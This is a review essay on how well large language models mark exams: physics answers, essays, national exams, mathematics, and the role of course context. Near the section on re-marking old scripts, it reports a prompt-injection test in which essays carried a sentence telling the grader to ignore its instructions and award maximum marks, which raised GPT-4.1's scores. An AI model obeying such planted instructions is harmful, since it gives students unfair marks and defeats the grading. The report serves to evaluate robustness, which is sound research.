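A model that marks programming exams well, as the best ones did at KAUST, may still mark essays poorly. The clearest evidence comes from Durham University, where Yeadon and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 each mark four sets of physics work: university exam questions, school and textbook questions, scientific plots, and essays. The researchers also averaged the models' marks into a "committee" mark.

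### Physics questions and plots

The exam set contained 771 questions from Durham papers of 2018 to 2022, mostly worth three to six marks each. Durham doesn't release the solutions, so the models marked these answers "blind", given only the question and the answer. The Spearman rank correlation between their marks and the human marks was between 0.61 and 0.69. On the 1,151 school and textbook questions, it was between 0.72 and 0.85 blind, and between 0.82 and 0.89 with the official solution. The solution also made every model's marks more accurate. Claude Opus 4.5's average error, for instance, fell from 12.0% of the available marks to 6.5%.

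The human markers' average error on the school and textbook questions was 5.1%, slightly lower than any model's. That figure understates their error, because the researchers compared each marker with a majority vote that included the marker's own mark. The exam questions have no human benchmark, because only the setter of each question marked its answers.

A bigger limitation is that no student wrote these answers. GPT-3.5 wrote all the answers to the school and textbook questions and 355 of the exam answers, and GPT-4 wrote the other 416 exam answers. The researchers could not use students' exam scripts, and Durham does not teach the school material. They treat their results as an upper bound on how well the models would grade real students' work. This seems right, because Mao and colleagues found that models marked machine-written mathematics more accurately than students' work. However,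 the Durham prompts asked for only a mark, without reasoning first. In a pilot with DeepSeek-V3.2, asking for reasoning reduced the error, so the main figures may understate how accurately the models could mark these answers.

The plots came from a laboratory skills module in which each submission had 14 plots, and three people scored each plot from 0 to 5. Only three of the models could read images. Their rank agreement with the human scores over the 1,400 plots was 0.84 for GPT-5.2, 0.88 for Gemini and 0.91 for Claude. For submission totals, which were out of 70, Gemini had the lowest mean absolute error, at 4.2. This was within the range of differences between pairs of human markers, 2.4 to 5.2. Although Claude ranked the plots best, its mean absolute error was 6.6.

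Rank agreement above 0.83 is impressive, but the set-up helped. The models received the notebook contents leading up to each plot, which the human markers did not. Some of the submissions were also AI-generated and scored much lower, averaging 40.7 out of 70 against 64.3 for the students' work. A grader that could only tell the two groups apart would get a good part of the ordering right, so agreement on the students' plots alone may well be lower.

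### A wrong answer key

The Durham researchers also tested the models with wrong reference solutions. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 corrupt the solutions to the school and textbook questions in simple ways, such as flipping a sign, doubling the main number or changing it by a factor of ten. The models' average errors rose to between 22% and 38% of the available marks, much higher than with no solution. On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, the models withheld between 29% and 60% of the marks on average. Rank agreement fell less sharply, to between 0.59 and 0.74.

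Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the models defer to the reference solution instead of checking the physics. This describes the behaviour fairly, but the prompt had told the models to compare each answer strictly with the solution, while also allowing credit for a correct alternative method. The study did not give human markers the corrupted solutions, so it can't show how many would have noticed the errors. One mistyped digit in an answer key could make every student who got the question right lose marks, so it would be wise for instructors to work through the key before running the model.

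Giving the models correct solutions also had a drawback. Without a solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that the humans had scored zero. One gave the force on the bottom of a swimming pool as about 4.2 million newtons, which is the force from the water alone, while the textbook's answer of 28 million includes air pressure. With the solution in the prompt, the number of such cases fell to two, but the number of fully correct answers that all five models scored zero rose from nine to 12. In one case the models rejected 9.361 yards because the textbook had rounded it to 9.4.

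### Essays and marked examples

The essay set had 55 scripts, each with five essays of about 300 words on subjects such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Five markers with experience of the module had marked every script out of 100. Marking blind, the models were far too harsh, averaging 52.4 against the humans' 66.3. Under British degree classes, that difference would turn a typical upper second into a lower second. Giving the models the written guidance that the human markers had used raised their average only to 53.6.

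The researchers then added five marked scripts to the prompt, taken from the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of the human marks. The models' average mark rose to 64.0, and the committee's MAE fell from 13.4 to 3.2, below the average difference of 6.8 between two human markers. But the committee's rank correlation with the average human mark was 0.03, and no model's was distinguishable from zero under any of the three conditions.

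This is possible because the human marks barely ranked the scripts either. The correlation between two markers averaged only 0.05. The marks had a standard deviation of 6.1, and if they follow a bell curve, two marks picked at random from the whole pile would differ on average by

$$\frac{2\times 6.1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\approx 6.9$$

which is almost exactly the 6.8 that separated two people marking the same script. When five such marks are averaged, most of the noise cancels and the averages bunch together around 66. With the reliability that the researchers report for a single marker, 0.035, the averages would have a standard deviation of about 2.9. Someone who gave every script 66 without opening it would then have an MAE of about 2.3, lower than the committee's.

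The models could therefore learn from the marked examples where marks usually fall, and they shifted their own marks toward that range. The standard deviation of their marks fell from 11.0 to 4.3, below that of the human marks. The models could hardly learn from the examples what makes an essay better, because the human markers were so inconsistent that the script at the 95th percentile was probably there largely by luck.

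It would be a mistake to conclude from this that models cannot rank essays. If $r$ is the reliability of one marker, even a perfect grader would correlate with the average of five markers at only

$$\sqrt{\frac{5r}{1+4r}}$$

or about 0.39 when $r$ is 0.035. With 55 scripts, the margin of error on each correlation is roughly 0.26 either way, so the test could barely have distinguished a good grader from a useless one. Yeadon and colleagues draw the practical lesson that a department should find out whether its own markers agree on a task before asking whether a model can do it.

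### National written exams

Essay markers are not always this inconsistent, and a detailed rubric gives a model more guidance. Estonia is moving its school-leaving exams onto computers, and *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) used essays from the 2024 trial, 781 from grade 9 and 764 from grade 12. Two people had marked each essay in nine categories, from argument to punctuation, for a total of 27 marks. The models marked each category in a separate pass. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025.

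In grade 9, the two best models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, had a mean absolute error (MAE) of about 2.7 against the average of the two human marks, and almost no bias. The worst, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave marks that were 3.7 too low on average, with an MAE of 4.2. Agreement was worse in grade 12. GPT-4.1's marks were 1.7 too high on average in grade 9 and 4.7 too high in grade 12, where the human marks averaged only 13.9. The two rubrics are similar, but examiners expect more of an 18-year-old. Warning against leniency in the prompt reduced this bias only to 4.3.

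Karjus and colleagues conclude that the models matched human accuracy and always stayed within the range of the human scores, but their results don't support the second claim. Depending on the model, 46% to 68% of the totals fell within the human range in grade 9, and 36% to 55% in grade 12. The range was also generous, because its lower end was the sum of the lower human mark in each category and its upper end was the sum of the higher. If one person gives 1 and 2 in two categories and the other gives 2 and 1, both totals are 3, but the range runs from 2 to 4. The study reports no rank agreement for the totals, so it doesn't show whether the models put the essays in the right order.

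For spelling, punctuation and layout, an older approach did as well as the language models or better. It used simple statistical models, trained on the human marks, to predict a mark from counts produced by grammar and spelling tools. These models could predict fractions of a mark, while the language models had to give whole numbers, which gave the older approach some advantage. Still, a language model may be the wrong tool for counting errors such as missing commas.

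In Finland, Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Ended High-Stakes Examinations with LLMs*, tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have since replaced. It marked 1,016 answers to a single geography question from the national matriculation exam, asking for a description of three types of rainfall. The correlation between its marks and the official ones was 0.87. On a scale of 0 to 15, 75% of the model's marks were within two points of the official mark, 22% were three or four points away, and 3% were further off. The model marked higher than the examiners in 54% of cases and lower in 23%.

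The study reports that translating answers from Finnish into English raised the share of GPT-4o's marks within two points of the human graders' from 75% to 85%. However, the researchers translated only the 254 answers on which GPT-4o had been at least three points out. Some disagreements that large will shrink by chance when the answers are graded again. The other 762 answers kept their marks from the Finnish version, so the 85% does not reflect any agreement that translation would have spoiled. The language effect may be real, but showing it would require translating all 1,016 answers.

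Short typed answers in software engineering gave similar agreement on totals. In October 2026, *Beyond Score Accuracy* reported on 3,041 answers to 50 questions at the Universidad Francisco de Vitoria in Spain, marked from 0 to 10 by an instructor and by three low-cost models. The correlations with the instructor's marks were 0.79 for Qwen-flash, 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On average, Qwen-flash gave 1.28 marks too many and DeepSeek gave 0.55 too few. All three models did best on questions about testing software, where there is a set procedure to describe, and worse on questions about software architecture.

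### Mathematics and mixed-format exams

Agreement on mathematics varies as widely as agreement on essays. In *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to grade short handwritten class tests at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, which could add at most one point to a final mark out of 20. For six questions, two experienced graders marked the same 30 answers. Without the model, their agreement with each other (quadratic weighted kappa, QWK) was between 0.70 and 0.96, depending on the question. When they could see the model's mark and reasons, their agreement with the model was between 0.87 and 0.91 on five questions. On the sixth, it was 0.79 for one grader and 0.50 for the other.

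The figures from assisted and unassisted marking are not comparable, because a grader who has just read the model's mark is likely to adjust their own towards it. The unassisted marks are better evidence. They differed from the model's by about as much as the two graders' marks differed from each other, with a median gap of one point out of ten. However, one grader in each pair had done the assisted round first, which may have influenced their unassisted marks. About 3% of the gaps between a grader and the model were larger than any between two graders. On the question with the worst agreement, both graders had applied a step that was missing from the written marking key.

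Agreement was much weaker on the discrete mathematics exam in Sapkota and Murshed's study. Across all six models and both prompts, the MAE on the total was between 8.0 and 18.4 marks. The human totals spanned only about 30 marks, so even the best model was off by more than a quarter of that range on average. No model's totals had a correlation above 0.58 with the human totals. On individual questions, the best models gave the instructor's exact mark 22% of the time.

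It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the models. The exam had 28 scripts and only one set of human marks, so we don't know how much two human markers would have differed. With so few scripts and a measured correlation of 0.58, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. The researchers also used commercial chat interfaces, and had to split the scripts into three batches for Gemini 3.5 Flash after poor results on the full set. The models therefore probably processed many students' scripts in one session, which Zhou and colleagues found can shift marks.

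The highest correlation in this group comes from a single course at King Abdulaziz University in Jeddah. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) used Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model work with files and run programs on its own, to mark a handwritten computer graphics exam answered in a mixture of Arabic and English. After one instruction, the model (Claude Opus 4.6) read the rubric files, divided 59 of the 60 scripts among ten copies of itself and finished in about 45 minutes. On 20 scripts that AlGhamdi had already marked, the correlation was 0.97 and the MAE was 0.85 out of 20. The model was 0.68 marks more lenient.

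Those figures overstate the agreement, because AlGhamdi calculated them after comparing the two sets of marks and correcting mistakes found on rereading. AlGhamdi raised eight human marks to match the model's, replaced seven of the model's marks with the human's, and changed three more human marks for one student's drawings. Correcting the model's mistakes before measuring its accuracy is bound to improve the result. Another 15 scripts, whose marks AlGhamdi did not change, give a better idea of the agreement. On those scripts, the correlation was 0.95, the MAE was 1.45, and the model was on average 1.18 marks more lenient than the human. With grade boundaries at 10, 14 and 17, an extra mark would move a fair number of students into a higher grade.

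Agreement also varied within the exam. It was nearly perfect on multiple-choice questions (QWK 0.98) and between 0.65 and 0.74 for written answers, drawings, analysis and argument. It was lowest, at 0.26 and 0.15, on two parts of a question about a friend's misleading advice on screen refresh rates. The model gave marks for correct definitions of hertz and frames per second even when the student had not addressed the advice. Marks for drawings were the least stable. When Claude Code marked the 15 scripts again a week later, only five drawings got the same mark.

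### Re-marking old scripts

The table gives the main results. Some rows have no human benchmark because the study had only one human mark per answer or did not report a comparable figure.

| Study | Work marked | Models | Model against human | Human against human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | 771 physics exam answers, AI-written, blind | Five, late 2025 | Spearman 0.61–0.69 | |
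| Yeadon and colleagues | 1,151 school and textbook physics answers, AI-written, with solution | Same five | Spearman 0.82–0.89 | All three agreed on 76.7% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 1,400 physics plots | Three of the five | Spearman 0.84–0.91; MAE 4.2–7.1 of 70 | MAE 2.4–5.2 |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 55 physics essay scripts, with marked examples | Same five | Spearman −0.02 to 0.11; MAE 3.0–5.9 of 100 | Spearman 0.05; MAE 6.8 |
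| Karjus and colleagues | 781 Estonian essays, grade 9 | Five, 2024–25 | MAE 2.7–4.2 of 27 | |
| Karjus and colleagues | 764 Estonian essays, grade 12 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 | MAE 3.4–5.0 of 27 | |
| Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra | 1,016 Finnish geography answers | GPT-4o (2024) | Correlation 0.87; 75% within 2 of 15 | |
| *Beyond Score Accuracy* | 3,041 software engineering answers | Three low-cost models | Correlation 0.79–0.82; MAE 1.2–1.6 of 10 | |
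| Vanhoyweghen and colleagues | Six mathematics questions, 30 answers each | GPT-5.1 | QWK 0.50–0.91, graders saw the model's mark | QWK 0.70–0.96 |
| Sapkota and Murshed | 28 discrete mathematics exams | Six, 2026 | Correlation at most 0.58; MAE 8.0–18.4 | |
| AlGhamdi | 15 computer graphics exams, uncorrected marks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Correlation 0.95; MAE 1.45 of 20 | |

Most of these studies had a model grade work that people had already marked. This is a sensible way to begin because it puts no student's result at risk, the model can grade without seeing the human marks, and researchers can try many models and prompts on the same scripts. A department can do the same with last year's exam to learn how far the model's marks differ from its own, in which direction and on which questions.

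Re-marking can't settle which mark was right when the two differ. AlGhamdi's corrections are a reminder that the human mark is sometimes wrong, but AlGhamdi was the course's only grader and knew which mark came from the model. A fairer check would give the disputed answers to another expert with both marks unlabelled.

Results on old scripts may also be better than they would be on a new exam. Sapkota and Murshed adjusted their prompt until the marks matched, adding a more generous instruction. A prompt adjusted this way has been fitted to those scripts and needs to be tested on new ones. The school and textbook questions in the Durham study are public along with their solutions, so they may have been in the models' training data.

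Students also wrote the old scripts for human readers, and they may write differently for a machine. Karjus and colleagues took 100 of the grade 9 essays and added a sentence telling the grader to ignore its instructions and give the maximum score. GPT-4.1's marks rose by an average of 6.4 out of 27. Every essay gained at least two marks, and one gained 16. Their prompt had no defence against this trick, and re-marking honest essays would not have revealed the weakness. A person reading the essay would probably spot the added sentence.

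### Sub-scores and diagnoses

Many grading systems also score separate aspects of an answer and write a comment for the student. These scores and comments can be poor even when the total is about right. In the software engineering study, each model scored an answer's coverage, reasoning and terminology separately, and the correlations between these scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.99. For Qwen-flash, the reasoning and terminology scores together accounted for about 98% of the variation in coverage scores.

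Some of this overlap is real, since students who cover the material well usually reason about it well too. The instructor gave only an overall mark, so the study can't show whether a person's sub-scores would have been more distinct. Marking each aspect in a separate prompt, as Karjus and colleagues did, might reduce the overlap, but they don't report whether it did.

The models' comments differed more clearly from the instructor's. The instructor pointed out a misconception in 15% of comments, and in 31.5% of those on the weakest answers, which earned 0 to 2 marks out of 10. The models did so in 5 to 7% of their comments, and no more often for the weakest answers. They mostly listed what was missing and suggested improvements. About half of their comments on the weakest answers contained praise, compared with 23% of the instructor's.

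The size of this gap is uncertain. The researchers detected misconceptions by searching the comments for words such as "confus" and "incorrect", which misses misconceptions explained in other words. The instructor's comments also averaged 59 words, against 23 to 28 for the models, so they had more room to mention misconceptions. But length alone wouldn't explain why the instructor, unlike the models, mentioned misconceptions so much more often on weak answers.

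AlGhamdi reports much better feedback from Claude Opus 4.6. Where students had lost marks, 92.8% of its explanations correctly identified what had gone wrong, though only three of 11 did so for drawings. AlGhamdi was again the sole judge. Claude Opus 4.6 was far stronger than the three low-cost models and had a detailed marking scheme, while they had only the instructor's ideal answer. The two studies also counted different things. A comment such as "You did not mention integration tests" can accurately explain a lost mark without correcting a student's belief that unit tests do the same job.

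## What the model does not know about the course

An instructor who has taught the course knows which definitions the class used, which steps students could leave out and what standard to expect. They can often tell which lecture the confusion in an answer came from. Little of this information appears in the exam paper or even the rubric, and a model has only as much of it as someone puts in the prompt.

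Schneider, Schenk and Niklaus (2023), in *Towards LLM-based Autograding for Short Textual Answers*, argued that the model's lack of knowledge about the course could be an advantage. They used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in mid-2023, to give a second opinion on two exams. One was an English-language master's exam in data science with 21 students and 16 questions. The other was a German-language bachelor's exam in information systems with 34 students, from which they took three longer questions. The model received no lecture material for either exam.

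The researchers used three prompts. In one, they gave the model a question and the instructor's answer, and asked how good the answer was and what it lacked. In another, they asked how good a student's answer to the question was. In the third, they gave the model a student's answer and the instructor's, and asked how close the two were. They left the question out of this prompt because GPT-3.5 sometimes neglected the instructor's answer when the question was included. Each time, the model had to pick a rating from a fixed list, such as "very close" to "very distant", and the researchers converted the rating into marks.

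GPT-3.5 rated most students' answers good or very good, including many that the instructor had marked down. When it compared them with the instructor's answer, its ratings varied more, but their correlation with the instructor's marks was still close to zero. None of its comments on the instructors' own answers led to a change. After reading its comments on the students' answers, the researchers made a few small adjustments. These concerned answers in poor English, which the model's paraphrase made easier to follow, and answers that used material from outside the lectures.

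One example of outside material comes from a question about the rise of GPT-3 around 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. The question asked which two of the factors "data, compute and algorithms" had mattered most. Some students named media coverage and public access, and GPT-3.5 rated their answers positively. The lecture had connected public release and media attention with the spread of ChatGPT, but much less with GPT-3, which at first only some scientists could use.

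Schneider and colleagues expected such disagreements, since many terms mean different things in different fields. But they believe the lack of context "can be highly valuable" in grading, because it offsets a lecturer's bias towards the material they taught.

The media coverage example doesn't support this very well. The question limited the choice to three factors, so the model could have seen without the lecture that media coverage was not one of them. Missing lecture material can't fully explain the near-zero correlation either, because that figure comes from the prompt that included the instructor's answer. GPT-3.5 was a poor grader. It gave an answer the same rating after the researchers swapped "minimum" and "maximum", and it criticised an answer about the advantages of decision trees for leaving out the disadvantages. Later models grade far better, so the 2023 figures don't show how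 well current ones grade. But even an excellent grader who has never attended the course may disagree with the instructor, and it helps to know when that disagreement is useful.

### One question under three conditions

The simplest cause of disagreement is a term with more than one definition. In an invented example, a computing exam offers 2 marks for the height of a binary tree, a structure in which each item branches into at most two others. The tree has one item at the top and two below it. Some textbooks count the links on the longest path down, which gives a height of 1, and others count the items, which gives 2. The lecturer counted items, but told the class they could count links if they said they were doing so.

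| Grader | Ida: "2" | Jonas: "1" | Lea: "1, counting links" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Model with the question only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Model with the reference solution, "2" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Model with an extract from the lecture | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Without context, this imaginary model happens to count links. It marks Ida too low and Jonas too high by the same amount, so its bias is zero although two of its three marks are wrong. Adding the reference solution corrects both marks, but Lea then loses hers because the solution gives one right answer and omits the lecturer's permission to use another. The model reproduces all the instructor's marks only when given the lecture extract. A more careful model might recognize both definitions and accept all three answers. It would then differ from the instructor only on Jonas, who has a reasonable complaint because the question did not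 specify which definition to use.

Large public exams have local definitions too. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge in Education*, describe a marking system for students preparing for the school-leaving exams in New South Wales, Australia. The state's exam authority publishes a glossary of instruction words, which says that an answer to an "explain" question must link causes to effects. A model that used the everyday meaning of "explain" might give full marks for a clear description.

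### Steps the course lets students skip

In the proof-based course mentioned earlier, the model was mostly too strict. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used the hardest proof question from an assignment in an undergraduate course on economics and computing, which had five subproblems, each building on the ones before. For each of 30 students, a graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025, independently chose a rubric category for every subproblem. The model's prompt included the rubric and the instructor's solution, and the model also had access to the student's earlier subproblems.

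On the first subproblem, all three graders agreed almost perfectly about the quality of the solutions. On the last, as described earlier, the assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time, but the model agreed with each of them only 33% of the time. With 30 students, the margin of error on that 33% runs from about 18% to 50%, so the gap is too large to be chance. Over all five subproblems, the assistants agreed with each other 87% of the time, and the model agreed with the graduate assistants 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63%.

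Mahinpei and colleagues read the solutions on which the graders differed. When the two assistants disagreed, one of them had often missed an error. The model judged errors more severely and also gave lower marks to students who had skipped logical steps, even where the course allowed this. A rubric that requires a complete proof doesn't specify how much detail counts as complete.

The assistants had all worked on this course, so they shared its conventions. A mathematician from another university, given only the rubric and the instructor's solution, might have objected to the same skipped steps. The study had no such grader, so it can't show how much of the disagreement came from missing context and how much from the small model's weakness.

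Human graders make other allowances that nobody writes down. In *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), teaching assistants often gave partial marks for a wrong final answer if the work showed a serious attempt. A model that followed the rubric exactly would grade such answers more harshly.

But a model that doesn't know the expected standard can also be too generous. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) reports that, in marking for a physics olympiad, the model sometimes gave partial marks to work that the examiners had scored zero, especially if it contained plausible symbols, tables or diagrams. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* describes a calculus answer that received 2 points from the teaching assistant and 5 from the model. The model's rubric gave separate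 credit for differentiating correctly, finding the critical points, classifying them and stating the maximum, while the assistant's rubric put all partly correct work of this kind into one low category. The study concludes that neither grader made a mistake, but the student's mark depends on which rubric applies, so somebody has to choose one.

### Valid answers that nobody taught

Context can also make a model too strict. *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* (2026) describes an engineering grading system in which a model answers yes-or-no questions about each solution. The researchers based these questions on the method taught in lectures. Valid methods that the questions didn't cover accounted for 13.2% of the disagreements between the model and human graders. Schneider and colleagues wanted a model to counter this bias towards taught material, but here the instructors had built it into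 the prompt.

Answers from outside the lectures are not always valid, as the media coverage example shows. Sometimes neither the question nor the solution states how precise an answer has to be. Yeadon and colleagues give this as the reason all five models overmarked a few answers at Durham even with the official solution, which contained a sample answer but did not specify how rigorous an answer had to be.

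### What a student wrote elsewhere in the exam

Instructors also use evidence from the student's other answers. Suppose an exam asks students to create a folder called "backup" and later to copy a file into it. A student who names the folder "backups" has made one small slip, and the later command is right only if it also uses "backups". If a model grades the later answer without the earlier one, "backups" looks like an error.

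*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* reports mistakes of this kind. Four models marked 1,200 answers to a command-line exam at the University of Vigo in Spain. Three instructors had marked the same answers independently. When the researchers read individual answers, they repeatedly found that models had taken off marks for file names or paths that differed from the reference solution, although the student had correctly created them in an earlier question. They don't report how often this happened. They doubt that including the whole exam in the prompt would be enough, because a human grader also considers whether an error reveals a misunderstanding.

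The result from the proof course supports them. The model could see each student's earlier work in that course, but its agreement with the assistants still fell sharply on the last subproblem. A grader also needs to know how the course treats an error that carries forward.

Courses differ on whether an early error should lose marks for later steps. In the chemistry exam, students usually got full marks for a later step if they applied the right method to a wrong value from an earlier one. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, describe a stricter decision at University College London. In one handwritten solution, they deliberately used 0.16 m instead of 0.15 m for the distance between two charged plates. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a minor slip, gave credit for the later steps and awarded 4 marks out of 5. The human marker gave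 1, reasoning that the wrong distance invalidated the rest of the calculation. Donaldson and colleagues acknowledge that another human might have marked it differently. The right mark depends on the course's marking rule, which a model can't work out from physics and has to be told.

### Plain mistakes

Some disagreements have nothing to do with the course, so more lecture material would not have prevented them. On one multiple-choice question in the Jeddah exam, a student circled the correct option, crossed it out and circled a wrong one. AlGhamdi found that Claude Code misread this correction, though it had handled the same kind of correction properly elsewhere on the paper. The engineering study attributes 7.5% of disagreements to another error, in which the model identified a student's expression as equivalent to the required answer and still marked it wrong.

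Instructors make plain mistakes too, and a model can catch them. The chemistry exam asked what mercury-203 becomes after beta decay. The answer is thallium-203, written Tl. One student appeared to write Ti, the symbol for titanium. The model gave no marks, while the teaching assistant gave full marks. The study suggests that the assistant probably misread the handwriting, and presents the case as showing an advantage of a grader that doesn't get tired.

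This may be too hard on the assistant. Beta decay moves an atom one place along the periodic table, and titanium is 58 places from mercury. A student who wrote "Ti" here very likely meant thallium, and either wrote the letter badly or misremembered the symbol. The assistant may have made a careless mistake or understood what the student meant. Whether a wrong symbol should lose the student the mark also depends on what the course requires.

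### What adding context does

Retrieval is the usual way to give a model more background. Software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question or the student's answer and adds the best matches to the prompt. *Enhancing LLM-Based Short Answer Grading with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chu, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, GradeRAG, built for three American middle-school science tasks. The system searched national science standards and scoring guidance. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, then graded each answer separately on three dimensions of scientific understanding.

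Retrieval raised accuracy in all nine combinations of task and dimension, but the highest kappa (like QWK, except that all disagreements count equally) was only 0.33. In one case, accuracy rose from 74% to 96% while kappa fell from 0.07 to zero. Nearly all the answers to that task belonged at the lowest level, and a grader that put every answer there would get the same result. The retrieved material may only have made the model give credit less often.

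Marked examples sometimes helped more. When Chu and colleagues added six answers that experts had scored and explained, kappa on one dimension of one task reached 0.60 with retrieved documents and 0.43 without them. The documents mattered less once the model had examples. They improved accuracy in seven of the nine combinations with three examples, but in only five with six. However, the examples made accuracy much worse on one dimension of another task.

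In *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders*, Zhao, Silva and Poulsen (2025) tested marked examples on a larger scale, using prompts with no reference solution. Each prompt included either no examples, five randomly chosen answers to the same question with the instructor's marks, or the five marked answers most similar to the one being graded. On about 2,500 answers from a data structures course, the correlation between GPT-4o's marks and the instructor's was 0.64 with no examples, 0.80 with random ones and 0.88 with similar ones. The three kinds of prompt ranked in the same order on two other sets of answers.

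Marked examples show how an instructor applied the standard, including allowances that the instructor may never have put into words. They also carry over the instructor's mistakes and prejudices. When a very similar answer is already in the prompt, the model may only have to copy its mark. This helps with a large class, but an instructor first has to mark some answers to every new question.

Solutions and mark schemes have less predictable effects. At KAUST, the reference solution made one model more accurate and another less accurate on the same exam, while at Durham a correct solution helped every model. The physicists in London had six models from 2024 and early 2025 mark 54 solutions written by GPT-4o, with and without the mark scheme. The table shows the correlation between each model's marks and the human marks.

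| Model | With mark scheme | Without mark scheme |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini-high | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| o1 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.26 | 0.63 |

Donaldson and colleagues stopped testing models without the marking scheme because they judged marking much less reliable without it. Their figures don't really support this, since four of the six correlations were higher without the scheme. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, and each model marked three solutions in one prompt, which may have made its judgements less precise. Later models, which marked one solution at a time, did much better, with Gemini 3.0 Pro reaching a correlation of 0.92. But the researchers tested these models only with the scheme, so we can't tell how much the scheme contributed.

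The command-line study gives clearer evidence that a rubric helps. Both of its prompts included course material, and one also included the instructors' rubric. Without the rubric, all four models were too strict and would have failed between 45% and 53% of the students, whereas the instructors failed 42.5% on average. With the rubric, every model's bias moved closer to zero and its error fell. The mean absolute error of Gemini 3.0 Pro, the most accurate model, fell from 0.144 to 0.100 marks on questions worth 0.25 to 1.25 marks. So the course material alone had not been enough to show the models how strictly to mark. Even with the rubric, the models fell well short of the instructors, who differed from one another by only 0.028 marks on average.

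Xu and colleagues found something similar with a state syllabus. Their system matches each question to the syllabus, generates marking criteria from it and then applies them. They compared it with a single prompt that gave GPT-5 the syllabus, the definitions of instruction words and five marked examples. The single prompt agreed better with a human tutor, reaching a concordance coefficient (the same quantity as QWK for numerical marks) of 0.81. When they gave a smaller model learning outcomes picked at random from the syllabus, its marks agreed with the tutor's about as well as before. The test covered only 37 questions and one tutor, who had marked under time pressure, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

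Xu and colleagues distinguish the written rules of marking, which official documents contain, from the rules of thumb that markers pick up through experience, such as how much evidence is enough or what a common half-right answer usually earns. The rules of thumb are closer to what a class and its instructor share, which may be why marked examples can help so much.

The highest agreement comes from *A RAG-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop Framework* (Abbi, Skouri and Raoufi, 2026), which gave GPT-4o the laboratory instructions, rubric, reference solution and course materials for 56 electronics reports. The model's marks correlated with the instructor's at 0.988 but were 3.55 points out of 100 lower on average. The mean absolute error was also 3.55, so the model practically never marked above the instructor. Adding 3.55 points to every mark would have left errors with a standard deviation of about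 1.3. Abbi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the system without retrieval, so they can't tell how much the course materials helped.

None of these studies compared a model's marks with and without the instructor's lectures. In 2023, Schneider and colleagues proposed giving the model the course material, which would be the most direct test of their argument. Adding text does not guarantee better marking, however. Zhou and colleagues found that including earlier students' reports in the prompt shifted later students' marks.

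### When a view from outside is a useful check

A grader from outside the course is most useful for checks that require knowledge of the subject but not of the course, such as whether a proof is valid or an unusual method gives the correct result. An instructor who has taught one method for ten years may read an unfamiliar one too quickly, while a model without the reference solution has no preferred method to compare it with. An outside grader can also help with clumsy writing, as in the 2023 study, although a paraphrase may make an answer clearer than the student's thinking was.

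On matters of convention, the model only applies a different standard from the course's. If it flags a missing step that the course let students skip, this shows that some other course might require the step. That could interest an instructor revising the syllabus, but it is no reason to lower the mark.

A model without lecture material is also biased, because it tends to favour whatever is common in the textbooks and web pages it learned from. Donaldson and colleagues saw early models use the standard Lorentz transformation in a relativity problem that needed its inverse, probably because the standard form appears far more often in physics texts. A grader with this bias could replace a lecturer's preferred convention with a more common one, and students who had learned the lecturer's convention would lose marks.

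The instructor can't tell from the mark alone which kind of disagreement has occurred, so they need to see the model's reasons. They can check a comment like "the second line loses a factor of two", while "the student does not justify the third step" raises a question of convention that they can usually answer at once. Schneider and colleagues found these decisions harder. They debated each one at length before changing a mark, and often couldn't tell whether the model's view deserved any weight. Much of the difficulty was surely due to GPT-3.5's vague comments, but checking reasons takes time with any model.

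It might help to mark each answer twice, once with the course context to estimate the mark and once without it to look for valid answers the instructor overlooked. If the two marks differ by more than repeated runs usually do, the context is probably the cause. The 2023 prompts came close to this design, but GPT-3.5 was too weak for the comparison to mean much.

### Which standard a student is owed

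Schneider and colleagues also write that grades should depend as little as possible on how a particular lecturer delivered the course. This is clearly right for a national exam, because students from hundreds of schools take the same paper and the published syllabus is the only standard they share. A marker who knows what one teacher told a class should ignore it.

In a university course, the lecturer often decides what to teach and also writes the exam. For many conventions, the only standard students have is what the lecturer said. If the lecturer allowed students to skip a step, taking marks off for skipping it would be unfair, even if most mathematicians would have written it out. But employers and other universities also use the grade to judge what a student can do, so a student who reached a correct answer by an untaught method has a good claim to the marks, unless the question required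 the taught one.

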